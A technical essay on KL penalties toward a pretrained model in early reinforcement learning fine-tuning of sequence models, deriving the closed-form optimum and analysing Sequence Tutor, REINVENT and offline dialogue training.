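# KL penalties toward a pretrained model in early reinforcement learning fine-tuning of sequence models

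## The penalized objective and its closed-form optimum

A sequence model is a neural network that produces text, a melody or some other string of symbols one element at a time. Developers usually train it first to predict the next element in a large body of existing examples. In reinforcement learning fine-tuning, which comes afterwards, the model generates outputs, a scoring rule gives each one a number (the reward), and training shifts the model toward outputs that score well. From 2016 on, researchers who fine-tuned models this way also subtracted a penalty for drifting from the starting model, measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. *Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2017) applied such a penalty to models that generate melodies and molecules. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI, 2019) applied it to language models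 scored by human judgment, and OpenAI still used it for InstructGPT, its 2022 model trained to follow written instructions.

The penalized problem has an exact solution that can be written in one line. Did the people who used the penalty know this solution, and if so, why did they run long training procedures to approach it? Answering these questions first requires some mathematics, mainly to show what the solution is and why writing it down does not yet produce a model that can generate text.

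### A language model as a policy

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes a state, takes an action and receives a reward. Its policy gives each possible action a probability in each state. Jaques and colleagues applied this to sequence models by treating the next token as the action and all the tokens so far as the state. A token is the unit the model generates, such as a word, part of a word, a character or a musical note. Multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens gives π(y|x), the probability of a whole output y given a prompt x.

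The notation follows Ziegler and colleagues. The policy π is the model being trained, and the reference model ρ is a frozen copy of it made before fine-tuning, so the two start out identical. The reward r(x,y) is a single number for a finished output. If a task gives rewards at intermediate steps, r is their sum.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) explains that if training maximizes only the average reward, the best policy gives all its probability to the highest-scoring output, or splits it among several if they tie. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse, and they point out that neither better exploration nor a perfect reward would fix it, because the collapsed policy is optimal for this objective. The paper cites reports of lost fluency and diversity in translation, summarization, story generation, dialogue and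 code.

When the reward is imperfect, the top-scoring output may be one that no reader wants. Ziegler and colleagues trained a classifier to recognize positive reviews and used its score as a reward. They write that optimizing this score without a constraint would lead to incoherent text.

Korbak and colleagues concede that there is a case for wanting only the single best answer in tasks like translation or summarization. But they argue that a full distribution lets developers measure the model's uncertainty, and that the single most probable output is often poor. The first argument seems stronger, because the second is about the most probable output, which need not be the highest-scoring one.

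### KL divergence and its direction

The penalty measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model:

KL(π‖ρ) = E_π[ log( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) ) ]

E_π is the average over outputs drawn from π, and the KL divergence is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. The log ratio can be negative for a single output, but its average under π cannot. Since log u never exceeds u − 1, the average of log(ρ/π) under π is at most the average of ρ/π − 1, which is at most zero. So KL(π‖ρ) is zero when the two models agree and positive otherwise.

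KL divergence depends on the order of the two models. If ρ gives an output probability 0.05 and π always produces that output, then KL(π‖ρ) is log 20, about 3.0 nats, but KL(ρ‖π) is infinite because ρ gives the other 95% of its probability to outputs that π never produces. The penalty uses KL(π‖ρ), which stays finite if the policy stops producing some of ρ's outputs but becomes infinite if the policy produces anything to which ρ gives probability zero. Fine-tuning under this penalty can therefore only reweight outputs that the reference model could already produce.

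An output's probability is a product over tokens, so its log ratio is a sum over tokens, and training can apply the penalty one token at a time. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) notes that the per-token penalties add up to the KL divergence over whole sequences if later steps count as much as earlier ones.

### Deriving the optimum

For a given prompt, the objective is

J(π) = E_π[r(x,y)] − β·KL(π‖ρ)

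The penalty coefficient β is positive and sets how much reward the objective subtracts for each nat of KL divergence from the pretrained model. Jaques and colleagues divide the reward by a constant c instead of multiplying the penalty by β. When c = β, their objective equals J/β, so the same policy maximizes both.

To find that policy, put both terms under one average, pull out −β, and write r/β as log exp(r/β):

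J(π) = −β·E_π[ log( π(y|x) / (ρ(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β)) ) ]

This is almost a KL divergence. The trouble is that the weights in the denominator, ρ(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β), do not add up to one. So add them up, call the total Z(x), and divide by it:

Z(x) = Σ_y ρ(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β)

π*(y|x) = ρ(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Now π* is a proper probability distribution, and the denominator equals Z(x)·π*(y|x). Substituting it brings log Z(x) out of the average as a constant:

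J(π) = β·log Z(x) − β·KL(π‖π*)

The first term does not depend on π. The KL divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the only policy that maximizes J, and the maximum is β·log Z(x). The argument assumes that the reward is fixed, that Z is finite (a bounded reward guarantees this), and that π can be any distribution. A real network may be unable to represent π* exactly, in which case the best weights are those that minimize KL(π‖π*).

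Earlier papers contain the substance of this identity, though Cohen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call it remarkable in *Soft Policy Optimization* and write that they had not found it in the literature on regularized reinforcement learning. Korbak and colleagues give it in an appendix, up to the constant. Kappen, Gómez and Opper (2009), in *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem*, write the cost of control as a KL divergence from unnormalized weights and obtain −log Z as the lowest possible cost. This is the same result with costs in place of rewards and β set to 1.

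The identity implies that an update that raises J by some amount lowers KL(π‖π*) by that amount divided by β, regardless of how the algorithm found the update or which model generated the outputs it learned from. Two teams that use the same ρ, r and β are therefore optimizing toward the same π*, even if their training methods are quite different.

Practical algorithms, however, maximize estimates of J, and a step that raises the estimate can lower J itself. "Closer" here means only a smaller KL(π‖π*), and a policy can make this small and still omit outputs that π* includes.

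### An example with three outputs

Suppose a prompt has only three possible outputs, with the probabilities and rewards below. An output's weight is its probability under ρ multiplied by exp(r/β), and each column of weights sums to Z.

| Output | ρ | r | Weight, β = 1 | π*, β = 1 | Weight, β = 0.5 | π*, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.70 | 0.03 |
| Second | 0.25 | 1 | 0.68 | 0.29 | 1.85 | 0.08 |
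| Third | 0.05 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.42 | 20.17 | 0.89 |
| Sum | 1.00 | | 2.38 | 1.00 | 22.72 | 1.00 |

The reference model has an average reward of 0.40. At β = 1, the optimum has an average reward of 1.55 and a KL divergence from ρ of 0.68 nats. At β = 0.5, these rise to 2.74 and 2.37 nats. Each extra point of reward multiplies an output's odds by exp(1/β), which is 2.7 at β = 1 and 7.4 at β = 0.5. Adding the same constant to every reward leaves the optimum unchanged, because it scales Z and the weights by the same factor.

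A collapsed policy that always writes the third output earns the full 3 points, but its KL from the reference model is 3.0 nats, so at β = 1 its J is almost exactly zero. The unchanged reference model has a J of 0.40, and the optimum has 0.87. A weak penalty barely protects against collapse. At β = 0.5, the collapsed policy's J is 1.50, which is higher than the reference model's and close to the maximum of 1.56. Its KL(π‖π*) is only 0.12 nats, although it never writes two of the three outputs.

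### Why the formula is not a generator

Running ρ and r once each gives the weight of a given output. Comparing the probabilities of two outputs is just as easy because Z cancels from their ratio, but sampling a new output from π* is harder.

*Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Based Sequential Models* (2019) distinguishes autoregressive models from energy-based ones. An autoregressive model, the ordinary kind of language model, normalizes its probabilities for each next token, so the probabilities of whole sequences also sum to one. An energy-based model gives each complete sequence an unnormalized weight, which must be divided by the sum of the weights over all sequences to get a probability. The formula for π* defines an energy-based model, and Z is that sum. In one task, Ziegler and colleagues had a model with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens write 24-token continuations, so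 Z has about 10¹¹³ terms for each prompt.

Z is the average of exp(r/β) over outputs of the reference model ρ, so one can estimate it by sampling outputs from ρ and averaging, as *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (2025) proposes. This works when ρ produces good outputs reasonably often. In the example at β = 0.5, the third output accounts for 89% of Z, and ten draws from ρ miss it 60% of the time. Even a good estimate of Z gives only one number per prompt, but generating an output requires a probability for every candidate token at every step.

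Those probabilities do have a formula. Write s for the prompt and the tokens so far, a for a candidate next token, and sa for s with a appended. Under π*, the probability of a after s is the total weight of all outputs that begin with sa, divided by the total weight of all outputs that begin with s. Define the soft value V(s) as

V(s) = β·log E_ρ[ exp(r/β) ]

where the average runs over the reference model's completions of s. The ratio of weights then becomes

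π*(a|s) = ρ(a|s)·exp( (V(sa) − V(s)) / β )

For a finished output V is simply the reward, and for the bare prompt it is β·log Z(x). In between, each value follows from the values one token later:

V(s) = β·log Σ_a ρ(a|s)·exp(V(sa)/β)

Cohen and colleagues explain that the soft value lies between the average reward of the completions, which it approaches when β is large, and the best reward among them, which it approaches when β is small. Multiplying the token formula across a whole output cancels the intermediate values and leaves the formula for π*(y|x).

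Suppose the first and third outputs of the example both start with "The" and the second with "A", and take β = 1. The reference model starts with "The" 75% of the time. The soft value accounts for everything that could follow the first token. It is 0.82 after "The" and 1.00 after "A", so π* lowers the probability of "The" slightly, to 0.71, even though the best output starts with it. The larger change comes at the next token, where the probability of continuing to the third output rises from 0.07 to 0.59.

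Replacing the soft value with an ordinary average gives a different policy. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023) uses the expected reward of the reference model's completions and applies a KL penalty only to the next token. It describes this formulation as more restrictive than the sequence-level one. In the example, the ordinary average after "The" is only 0.20, and a policy based on it would start with "The" 57% of the time.

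Kappen and colleagues compute such values backwards from the end, which is practical when many paths lead through the same few states. Even on a small problem, planning 11 steps for four blocks on six positions, their exact method took about 15 gigabytes of memory. In text, every prefix is a separate state, so no two paths meet and the table of values grows as fast as the number of possible texts. Researchers therefore had to train a network to approximate either the values or π* itself.

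All of this came from control theory. In *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems*, Todorov penalized a controller for its KL divergence from an uncontrolled random process and derived the optimal transition probabilities in closed form, given the value function. Kappen and colleagues recast the control problem as minimizing a single KL divergence. Rawlik, Toussaint and Vijayakumar (2012) derived related methods that learn from samples in *On Stochastic Optimal Control and Reinforcement Learning by Approximate Inference*. Jaques and colleagues credit all three under the name KL-control.

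Rawlik and colleagues also warn that the closed form requires a controller that can produce any transition, which few physical systems allow. Text generation meets this condition because the policy sets the next token's probabilities directly, and appending a token has only one possible result. In *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, Levine (2018) states more generally that the match between this kind of control and probabilistic inference is exact when actions have deterministic effects.

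### Where the training outputs and the labels come from

On-policy optimization updates the policy on outputs newly sampled from it, because the gradient of J, the direction in which to change the network's weights, is an average over the policy's own outputs. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm that Ziegler and colleagues used, estimates this gradient from a batch of new outputs, limits how far each update can move the policy, and then discards the batch.

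Off-policy optimization learns from outputs that came from somewhere else: an earlier version of the policy, another model, a person. The closed form shows why this can work. Rearranged, it reads

β·log( π*(y|x) / ρ(y|x) ) = r(x,y) − β·log Z(x)

and this holds for every output that ρ can produce, no matter who wrote it. One can therefore adjust π until the two sides agree on whatever outputs are available. If the collection contains no good outputs, of course, agreement on it reveals little about where the good ones are.

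Cohen and colleagues criticize on-policy training as wasteful because a model may need thousands of attempts at a hard programming problem to find a correct answer, which is then used for one small update. On-policy training evidently has some benefit, though, since they also grant that PPO, an on-policy method, consistently beats methods that learn only from a fixed dataset.

Online data collection, despite the similar name, is a separate matter that concerns the human labels. Ziegler and colleagues trained a reward model, a network that predicts which output people prefer, and used its score as r. In their offline setting, people compared only outputs of the original language model, and the reward model stayed fixed while PPO ran. In their online setting, people kept labeling outputs of the current policy, and the researchers retrained the reward model 19 times during training.

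The optimization was on-policy in both settings because PPO sampled fresh outputs from π, but the target differed. With a fixed reward model and a fixed β, π* stays the same for the whole run, whereas each retraining of the reward model changes r and therefore π*.

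## Sequence Tutor for melodies and molecules, 2016–2017

In November 2016 Magenta, a Google research project on machine-generated music and art, announced a training method called RL Tuner. Magenta's *Tuning recurrent networks with reinforcement learning* (2016) presents it as a way to teach a melody model rules of music theory while preserving what the model learned from data. Within a year Jaques and colleagues had extended the method to molecules and renamed it Sequence Tutor.

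Sequence Tutor started from a recurrent neural network (RNN), a network that reads a sequence one element at a time and carries a memory forward, trained to predict the next note of a melody. Its melodies wandered, and 63.3% of the notes it played were part of excessive repetitions of a single note. Reinforcement learning can penalize such faults directly, and several teams had already applied it to pretrained sequence models. Ranzato and colleagues and Bahdanau and colleagues had trained translation models to improve their BLEU score, which measures overlap with a human translation, and Li and colleagues had tuned a dialogue model with hand-written rewards.

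Jaques and colleagues argue that all of this work used pretraining mainly to get reinforcement learning started, because training from scratch has trouble converging. Reinforcement learning then overwrote what the model had learned in pretraining. This does no harm if the reward covers everything the developers want, but nobody can write such a reward for a pleasing melody. Jaques and colleagues therefore wanted the data to supply most of the model's behavior, and the reward only to correct particular faults.

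The trained RNN supplies the starting weights for three networks. The Q-network learns a value for each possible next note, and these values determine the policy π. The target network's weights move 1% of the way toward the Q-network's weights at each update. The Reward RNN stays fixed and serves as the reference model ρ.

A Q-value estimates the total reward from playing a certain note now and playing well afterwards. Each training example is a single step of a melody (the notes so far, the next note and its reward). Training moves the Q-value toward a target, which is the reward for that note plus the target network's value for the best note to play after it. The target network changes slowly, which keeps the Q-network's latest errors from immediately affecting its targets. The target doesn't depend on which policy chose the note, so Jaques and colleagues could keep old steps in a replay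 memory and train on them after the policy had changed. The method is off-policy in this sense, but the stored melodies still came from earlier versions of the network, with some random notes mixed in, and not from human composers.

### Q-learning, Ψ-learning and G-learning

The paper compares three versions of this training. The simplest, which Jaques and colleagues themselves call naïve, adds the log-probability of each note under ρ to its reward, so that the network earns

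log ρ(a|s) + r(s,a)/c

for playing note a after the notes s. This looks like a KL penalty but is only half of one. With c = β, the penalized objective divided by β is the average of r/β + log ρ − log π, and the naïve version leaves out the last term. The average of −log π is the entropy of the policy, which measures how widely the policy spreads its probability. Without the entropy term nothing rewards variety, so the best policy always produces the one sequence with the largest ρ(y)·exp(r(y)/β). That sequence is the most probable output of π*. In the three-output example of the previous section, at β = 1, it is the third output, every time.

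A model that composes only one melody is of little use, so after training Jaques and colleagues sample notes in proportion to exp(Q). This restores variety but does not produce π*, because a Q-value reflects only the best continuation, whereas the soft value sums over all of them. In the example, "The" leads to two outputs with weights of 0.70 and 1.00, but its Q-value includes only the 1.00. Sampling by exp(Q) would therefore start with "The" 60% of the time instead of 71%. The second output would become the most common at 40%, ahead of the third at 35%, although the third is the most likely under π*.

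Generalized Ψ-learning puts the entropy term back. Jaques and colleagues write down the penalized objective, solve for the best policy at each step, and obtain

π*(a|s) ∝ exp(Ψ(s,a))

Ψ(s,a) = log ρ(a|s) + r(s,a)/c + log Σ_a′ exp(Ψ(sa,a′))

The only difference from the Q-learning target is that a log-sum of exponentials replaces the maximum. These two lines are the closed-form optimum, token by token. Suppose that the whole reward arrives at the end. Then

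Ψ(s,a) = log ρ(a|s) + V(sa)/β

solves the second line, where V is the soft value from the previous section, and putting this into the first line gives back the token formula for π*. At the very start of the sequence, the log-sum equals log Z. If some rewards arrive along the way, the same holds with a V that counts only the rewards still to come.

Jaques and colleagues thus knew the optimum and built their training on it. The Q-network learns to match the right-hand side of the second line, computed with the target network's values. They did not have V, so they needed the long training run to estimate it.

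G-learning uses the same equations in other variables. The network learns G = Ψ − log ρ, which is V(sa)/β when the reward comes at the end, and the policy becomes

π(a|s) ∝ ρ(a|s)·exp(G(s,a))

Here the reference model contributes to the choice of every note, and the network only has to learn a correction to that model's predictions. Since Ψ and G differ by a known quantity, both methods have the same solution.

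The names Ψ-learning and G-learning both came from control theory, where the original methods used different reference policies. In the Ψ-learning of Rawlik and colleagues, the agent stays close to its own policy from the previous iteration, so the penalty slows learning without changing its goal. Fox and colleagues, who introduced G-learning, penalized divergence from a uniform policy to keep Q-values from becoming too high. Jaques and colleagues instead used a fixed model trained on data, which made the penalty part of the goal.

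Jaques and colleagues also explain why knowing the target distribution was not enough. Reward augmented maximum likelihood, a method for training translation models, draws samples from a distribution proportional to the exponential of the reward and trains the model to imitate them. This works for translation because changing a few words of a correct translation can produce good samples. They write that no such shortcut exists for melodies and molecules, where the whole problem is to produce sequences with high rewards.

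The idea of mixing rewards seems to have preceded the control theory. The abstract of the workshop paper on RL Tuner, *Tuning Recurrent Neural Networks with Reinforcement Learning* by Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2017), describes the pretrained network as supplying part of the reward. The derivations from the penalized objective were in an appendix, and the acknowledgements thank three researchers, including Sergey Levine, for discussions of stochastic optimal control. In the Sequence Tutor paper, the derivations moved into the main text and KL-control into the title, and the introduction contrasts the method with "simply using the Reward RNN to supply part of the rewards". Outsiders continued to describe the method in the earlier way for a while. A survey, *Music Generation by Deep Learning* (2017), credits RL Tuner with pioneering reinforcement learning for melodies and describes its reward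 as combining similarity to the pretrained model with respect for the user's rules.

### What the discount factor changes

Jaques and colleagues derive all this without discounting, but their training losses multiply the value of the next state by a discount factor γ, which they set to 0.5 for melodies and 0.95 for molecules. This discounting, though routine in Q-learning, moves the solution away from π*.

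To see why, write W(s) for the log-sum of exp(Ψ) after the partial sequence s. With the discount,

W(s) = log Σ_a ρ(a|s)·exp( r(s,a)/c + γ·W(sa) )

and the policy gives note a the probability

π(a|s) = ρ(a|s)·exp( r(s,a)/c + γ·W(sa) − W(s) )

Now multiply these probabilities along a whole sequence y. If γ is 1, each W appears once with a plus and once with a minus, everything in between cancels, and only W at the start remains, which is log Z. If γ is below 1, a remainder of (1 − γ)·W survives at every intermediate step:

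π(y) = ρ(y)·exp( r(y)/c − W(start) − (1 − γ)·Σ W(s) )

The sum runs over the partial sequences that y passes through, so a sequence loses probability relative to π* when its beginnings are promising. The resulting distribution maximizes an objective that discounts both the reward and the KL penalty with every further token, rather than maximizing the average reward of whole melodies minus β times their KL divergence from ρ.

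The example with three outputs shows the direction of the error. With β = 0.5 and γ = 0.5, which match the melody settings, and every output two tokens long, π* starts with "A" 8% of the time and the discounted policy 15% of the time. The probability of the best output drops from 89% under π* to 82% under the discounted policy.

Discounting has a larger effect over longer sequences than over two tokens. At γ = 0.5, a reward ten notes ahead counts for about a thousandth of its value, so distant rewards barely affect which note the model chooses. At γ = 0.95, a score given at the last character of a 40-character molecule counts for 14% of its value when the model chooses the first character. For a ten-character molecule, the figure is 63%, which gives short molecules an advantage that they don't have under the undiscounted objective.

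Jaques and colleagues' results come from a policy trained toward a different target from the one they derived. But they were not trying to approximate π* as closely as possible, and a shorter horizon probably made the values easier to learn.

### The melody experiments

The melody model learned from 30,000 songs in MIDI, a file format that records notes rather than sound. It chooses among 38 actions at each step: 36 pitches, ending a note, and doing nothing. The rewards encode rules of composition and differ widely in size. A melody loses 100 points every time it repeats a note excessively, and gains only 3 at the end for having a single highest or lowest note. The results below come from 100,000 melodies per model with c = 0.5, which Jaques and colleagues chose because they thought it produced the best-sounding melodies.

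| Measure | Before tuning | Q-learning | Ψ-learning | G-learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes excessively repeated | 63.3% | 0.0% | 0.02% | 0.03% |
| Notes outside the key | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.6% | 28.7% |
| Melodies starting on the key's home note | 0.9% | 28.8% | 28.7% | 0.0% |
| Large leaps resolved | 77.2% | 91.1% | 90.0% | 52.2% |
| Notes in a motif | 5.9% | 75.7% | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Melodies with a single highest note | 64.7% | 56.4% | 59.4% | 37.1% |

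The repeated notes disappeared because no preference of the pretrained model could outweigh the penalty. Dividing a penalty of 100 by c = 0.5 puts −200 into the exponent, so each violation multiplies a melody's weight by about 10⁻⁸⁷. The other rows are more informative about how the two sources of information combine. Q-learning and Ψ-learning improved most of the targeted measures, but the share of melodies with a single highest note fell. Jaques and colleagues suspect that the bonus of 3 points was too small. The discount is an equally plausible explanation, because at γ = 0.5 a bonus at the end of the melody has little effect on any but the last few notes.

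G-learning did much worse, although in theory it has the same solution as Ψ-learning. More than a quarter of its notes were out of key, compared with 0.1% for the pretrained model, even though the reward encouraged staying in key. Jaques and colleagues noticed that its melodies were chaotic and still contained runs of repeated notes. They suggest this is because the policy mixes ρ directly into each choice, and ρ strongly favors repetition. Since ρ has the same weight in the solution of Ψ-learning, this can explain only how training went, not the solution it was meant to reach.

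The starting weights are another possible explanation. If the G-network began as a copy of the pretrained RNN, as the description of the method implies, then G started equal to log ρ up to a constant, and the first policy was proportional to ρ·ρ, with the pretrained model counted twice. A Ψ-network with the same starting weights begins with a policy equal to ρ. This is an inference from the setup, and Jaques and colleagues did not test it.

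To check whether the tuned models retained what they had learned from data, Jaques and colleagues tracked the average log-probability under ρ of the notes the models produced. All three versions scored higher than a fourth model that started from the same weights but trained on the music rewards alone. That model fell to an average of −3.65, a typical probability of about 0.026 per note. Since 0.026 is one in 38, Jaques and colleagues call it essentially a random policy from the viewpoint of the pretrained model. The comparison is a little loose, because a policy that picked notes at random would score well below −3.65 unless ρ gave every note the same probability. But the result does show that starting from a pretrained model preserves very little once the rewards favor different behavior, which was the complaint about earlier work that had motivated the project.

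The tracked quantity omits the log π part of the KL divergence, so a policy that repeats a single likely melody can score well on it and still be far from ρ. Ψ-learning penalizes both parts and Q-learning only one, so it is unfortunate that the evaluation tracked only the part they share.

Jaques and colleagues collected 192 ratings from online workers, each comparing two melodies from different models. Listeners preferred melodies from all three tuned models to those from the pretrained one (p < 0.001). Q-learning and Ψ-learning also beat G-learning but did not differ significantly from each other, so this comparison gives no reason to prefer Ψ-learning's correct penalty over Q-learning's naïve one. Ratings of single pairs would be unlikely to show an advantage anyway, because the entropy term is meant to make a model's melodies differ from one another, and each rating covered only one melody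 per model.

### The molecule experiments

For molecules, the model generates SMILES strings, which represent a chemical structure as a line of characters for atoms, bonds and rings. Many strings of these characters do not describe a possible molecule, and the pretrained model produced valid ones only 30.3% of the time. Sequence Tutor raised this to 35.8%, a modest gain given that the reward targeted validity. According to the paper's text, these results come from Ψ-learning, but the column in the results table is labeled "Q", so it is not quite clear which algorithm produced them.

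The molecules' average score for drug-likeness (QED, on a scale from 0 to 1) fell from 0.678 to 0.417 after tuning. The paper's introduction nevertheless claims that the tuned model's molecules score higher on druglikeness. The claim may refer to another target, an estimate of how readily a molecule dissolves in oil rather than water, which chemists also use to judge drug candidates. A reward that adds up several properties can rise while one of them falls, and the KL penalty does not prevent this.

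The model also exploited the reward. Olivecrona, Blaschke and colleagues at AstraZeneca write in *Molecular De-Novo Design through Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) that Sequence Tutor needed hand-written rules to penalize undesirable strings, and that even with these rules it could produce unrealistically simple molecules that met the requirements more easily than complex ones.

The closed form suggests why the penalty did not stop this. A policy that always writes the same string y has a KL divergence of −log ρ(y) from the pretrained model, and a short string has few characters that add to this sum. If the pretrained model writes a certain string once in a thousand attempts, a policy that writes nothing else has a divergence of 6.9 nats, which a large enough reward outweighs. The penalty protects against strings that the pretrained model would almost never write. Simple molecules are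 not among these, and the discount, as computed above, favors them further.

### REINVENT

Olivecrona and colleagues took over the idea of a frozen pretrained model and trained in a different way. Their method, which became known as REINVENT, starts from an RNN that they trained on 1.5 million molecules from ChEMBL, a public database of compounds. A scoring function S rates each finished molecule between −1 and 1. They then define what they call an augmented likelihood,

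log ρ(y) + σ·S(y)

where σ is a constant that sets the weight of the score, and they train the policy to match it by minimizing the squared difference:

[ log ρ(y) + σ·S(y) − log π(y) ]²

With r = S and β = 1/σ, the augmented likelihood is the logarithm of ρ(y)·exp(r(y)/β), the numerator of π*. Olivecrona and colleagues want a policy "anchored" to the pretrained model, and they write this target down directly rather than deriving it by maximizing a penalized objective. REINVENT defines its target over whole molecules, so it needs neither a discount nor a value for partial strings, whereas Jaques and colleagues solved for the optimum one token at a time.

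However, the formula omits the division by Z, so no policy can bring the loss to zero on every molecule unless Z equals 1. This leaves open what training converges to when Z is not 1.

Since the augmented likelihood equals log π*(y) + log Z, the loss is

[ log( π*(y)/π(y) ) + log Z ]²

Suppose that each update samples a batch of molecules, treats them as given, and follows the gradient of this loss. For one molecule the gradient is

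−2·[ log( π*(y)/π(y) ) + log Z ]·∇log π(y)

Its average over the policy's own samples splits into two parts. The part with log Z is a constant times the average of ∇log π(y), which is zero because probabilities sum to one. The other part is exactly 2·∇KL(π‖π*). By the identity in the previous section, the average update therefore moves the policy in the direction that increases the penalized objective J, and training settles at π*. Omitting log Z only adds noise, because the log Z part doesn't average to exactly zero within a single batch.

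The cancellation depends on sampling the molecules from the current policy. With molecules from any other source, the average of ∇log π(y) is generally not zero, so a positive log Z would raise the probability of whatever molecules were in the batch, good or bad. REINVENT samples 128 molecules from the current policy, scores them, makes one update and samples again, so it was training on-policy toward the closed-form optimum two years before Ziegler and colleagues.

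Olivecrona and colleagues describe their goal slightly differently, as maximizing the policy's expected return, where the return is the negative of the squared difference. Taken literally, this goal would also reward the policy for favoring molecules with a small mismatch. A second-derivative calculation shows that π* is then a stable solution only if log Z is below 1. Above that, the policy could reduce its expected loss by moving away from π*. An update that treats the sampled batch as fixed omits this incentive, so the practical procedure behaves better than optimizing the stated goal literally would.

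They also considered REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, which raises the probability of each sampled output in proportion to its reward. They call their own loss "more natural" than REINFORCE with either S or log ρ + σ·S as the reward. The mathematics supports this preference, since using S alone makes the policy collapse onto the highest-scoring molecules. Using log ρ + σ·S leaves out the entropy term, as the naïve Q-learning of Jaques and colleagues does, and so has the same deterministic optimum. The squared loss keeps the policy spread out because it contains −log π. In the first update, when π still equals ρ, the difference inside the square is just σ·S, so REINVENT and plain REINFORCE move in the same direction. Their updates diverge as π moves away from ρ.

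Unlike Jaques and colleagues, Olivecrona and colleagues explicitly state why they chose to learn a policy directly rather than values. First, they wanted a stochastic policy, and such methods can learn an optimal policy that is stochastic. Second, the pretrained model is already a policy, so it might need only a small change to become a good one. Third, molecules are short strings that a network generates quickly, so it can produce enough samples to keep the noise in the gradient down. The first reason does not really count against Ψ-learning, whose optimum is also stochastic, but the other two are practical and fit the task.

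In the main demonstration, the team tuned the model to propose molecules that act on the dopamine receptor DRD2. They scored the molecules with a classifier they had trained on known active and inactive compounds. After tuning, the classifier predicted activity for more than 95% of the generated molecules. This alone shows only that the policy learned to satisfy its reward. It is more persuasive that the model also generated compounds with experimentally confirmed activity that neither the generator nor the classifier had been trained on.

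Drawing fresh samples for every update requires many evaluations of the scoring function. According to *Faster and more diverse de novo molecular optimization with double-loop reinforcement learning* (2022), the first REINVENT paper used 384,000 evaluations to tune the model, or 3,000 batches of 128. That many is practical with a classifier but not with a slow physical simulation. The 2022 paper's method uses each evaluation more than once. Since one molecule can be written as many different SMILES strings, the method rewrites the sampled molecules as other strings and trains on these too, with the scores it already has. The rewritten strings are no longer samples from the policy, so the missing log Z should begin to matter.

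*Uncertainty-aware reinforcement learning for chemical language models* (2026) builds on REINVENT4, a later version of the software that still uses this formula. REINVENT4's loss is the squared difference between the policy's log-likelihood and the sum of log ρ and a score, with no term for log Z.

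## Dialogue models trained offline from conversations, 2019

At the end of June 2019, Natasha Jaques, the first author of the Sequence Tutor paper, and a team mainly from MIT posted *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*. They used the same penalty to train chatbots, with rewards that came largely from how people reacted in conversation. A program can compose and score melodies by itself, but a person has to answer each new chatbot reply, so the team collected conversations first and then trained only on that fixed set. Researchers call this offline or batch reinforcement learning.

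The researchers collected the conversations by training over 40 dialogue models on film scripts and casual Reddit threads and putting them online for people to chat with. This produced 14,232 pairs of a user's input and a bot's response. They computed the rewards from the text. For example, a classifier trained to predict the emojis in tweets estimated the user's sentiment, and a count of strings such as "ha" and "lol" measured laughter.

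Sequence Tutor learned from melodies generated by recent versions of its own network. But in the dialogue work, other models had written every reply in the dataset, and the model being trained did not converse with people during training.

### Why Q-learning overrates unfamiliar words

In principle, Q-learning can use any collection of conversations, because its target does not depend on who chose each word. In practice, training on a fixed collection often fails. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) showed this with a simulated hopping robot in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*. In one test, two agents ran the same algorithm on identical data, but only one of them was collecting the data as it learned. The other agent did much worse in every trial.

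They call the cause extrapolation error. A network gives a value to every action, including actions missing from the data, and nothing in training corrects the values of those missing actions. Some will be too low and some too high, but the target uses the highest value among the next actions, so it picks out the ones that are too high.

A large vocabulary makes this overestimation much worse. Suppose that every next action has a true value of 0, and that the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages about 1.4 with 8 actions, a typical number for a video game, and about 4.0 with the 20,000 words of the dialogue models. Q-learning then passes this overestimate back to the previous word.

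An agent that can explore will try an action it overrates, get less reward than it expected and lower its estimate. Fujimoto and colleagues point out that a fixed batch never provides this correction. The dialogue batch was also too small to cover more than a tiny fraction of the possible word combinations. Its 14,232 replies, of at most 30 tokens each, contain no more than 427,000 tokens, while a vocabulary of 20,000 allows 400 million pairs of adjacent words.

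Their remedy, Batch-Constrained Q-learning (BCQ), trains a second model to imitate the data, draws a few candidate actions from it and chooses the one with the highest estimated value. Jaques and her team adapted BCQ to words and used this version, DBCQ, as their main baseline. Their own method kept the whole vocabulary available but penalized words that were unlikely under the pretrained model.

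### The penalty as a correction

In the notation used here, the KL-control version of the Q-function is

Q(s,a) = E_π[ Σ ( r/c + log ρ − log π ) ]

where the sum runs over the current word and all later ones. Apart from the discount, this is the familiar penalized objective divided by β, with c = β, counted from word a onward. The penalty has a second job here besides keeping the text fluent. The log ρ term lowers the value of words that the reference model considers implausible, and these tend to be the words that the batch doesn't cover. At c = 2, the setting the team used, a word with a probability of one in a million needs an estimated reward 21.6 points higher than that of a word with a probability of one in 20 to draw level with it.

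If the reference model in the example above divides nearly all its probability evenly among 20 words, the penalty on the other 19,980 is too large for any of them to be the maximum. The maximum is then about 1.9 too high instead of 4.0. The log-sum in Ψ-learning reduces the average error to less than 0.5. Values can still be wrong for plausible words missing from the batch, because the penalty does not correct them.

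The abstract of a revised version, *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Human Preferences in Dialog* (Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2020), states this second motive explicitly: the constraint "reduces extrapolation error". The original G-learning had a similar purpose, but its uniform reference policy gave plausible and implausible actions the same probability.

*Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2019) classifies the method as a value penalty, which means the learned values include the penalty. A word therefore also loses value if its only rewarding continuations are implausible. The alternative is to learn ordinary values and penalize the policy only when it chooses an action.

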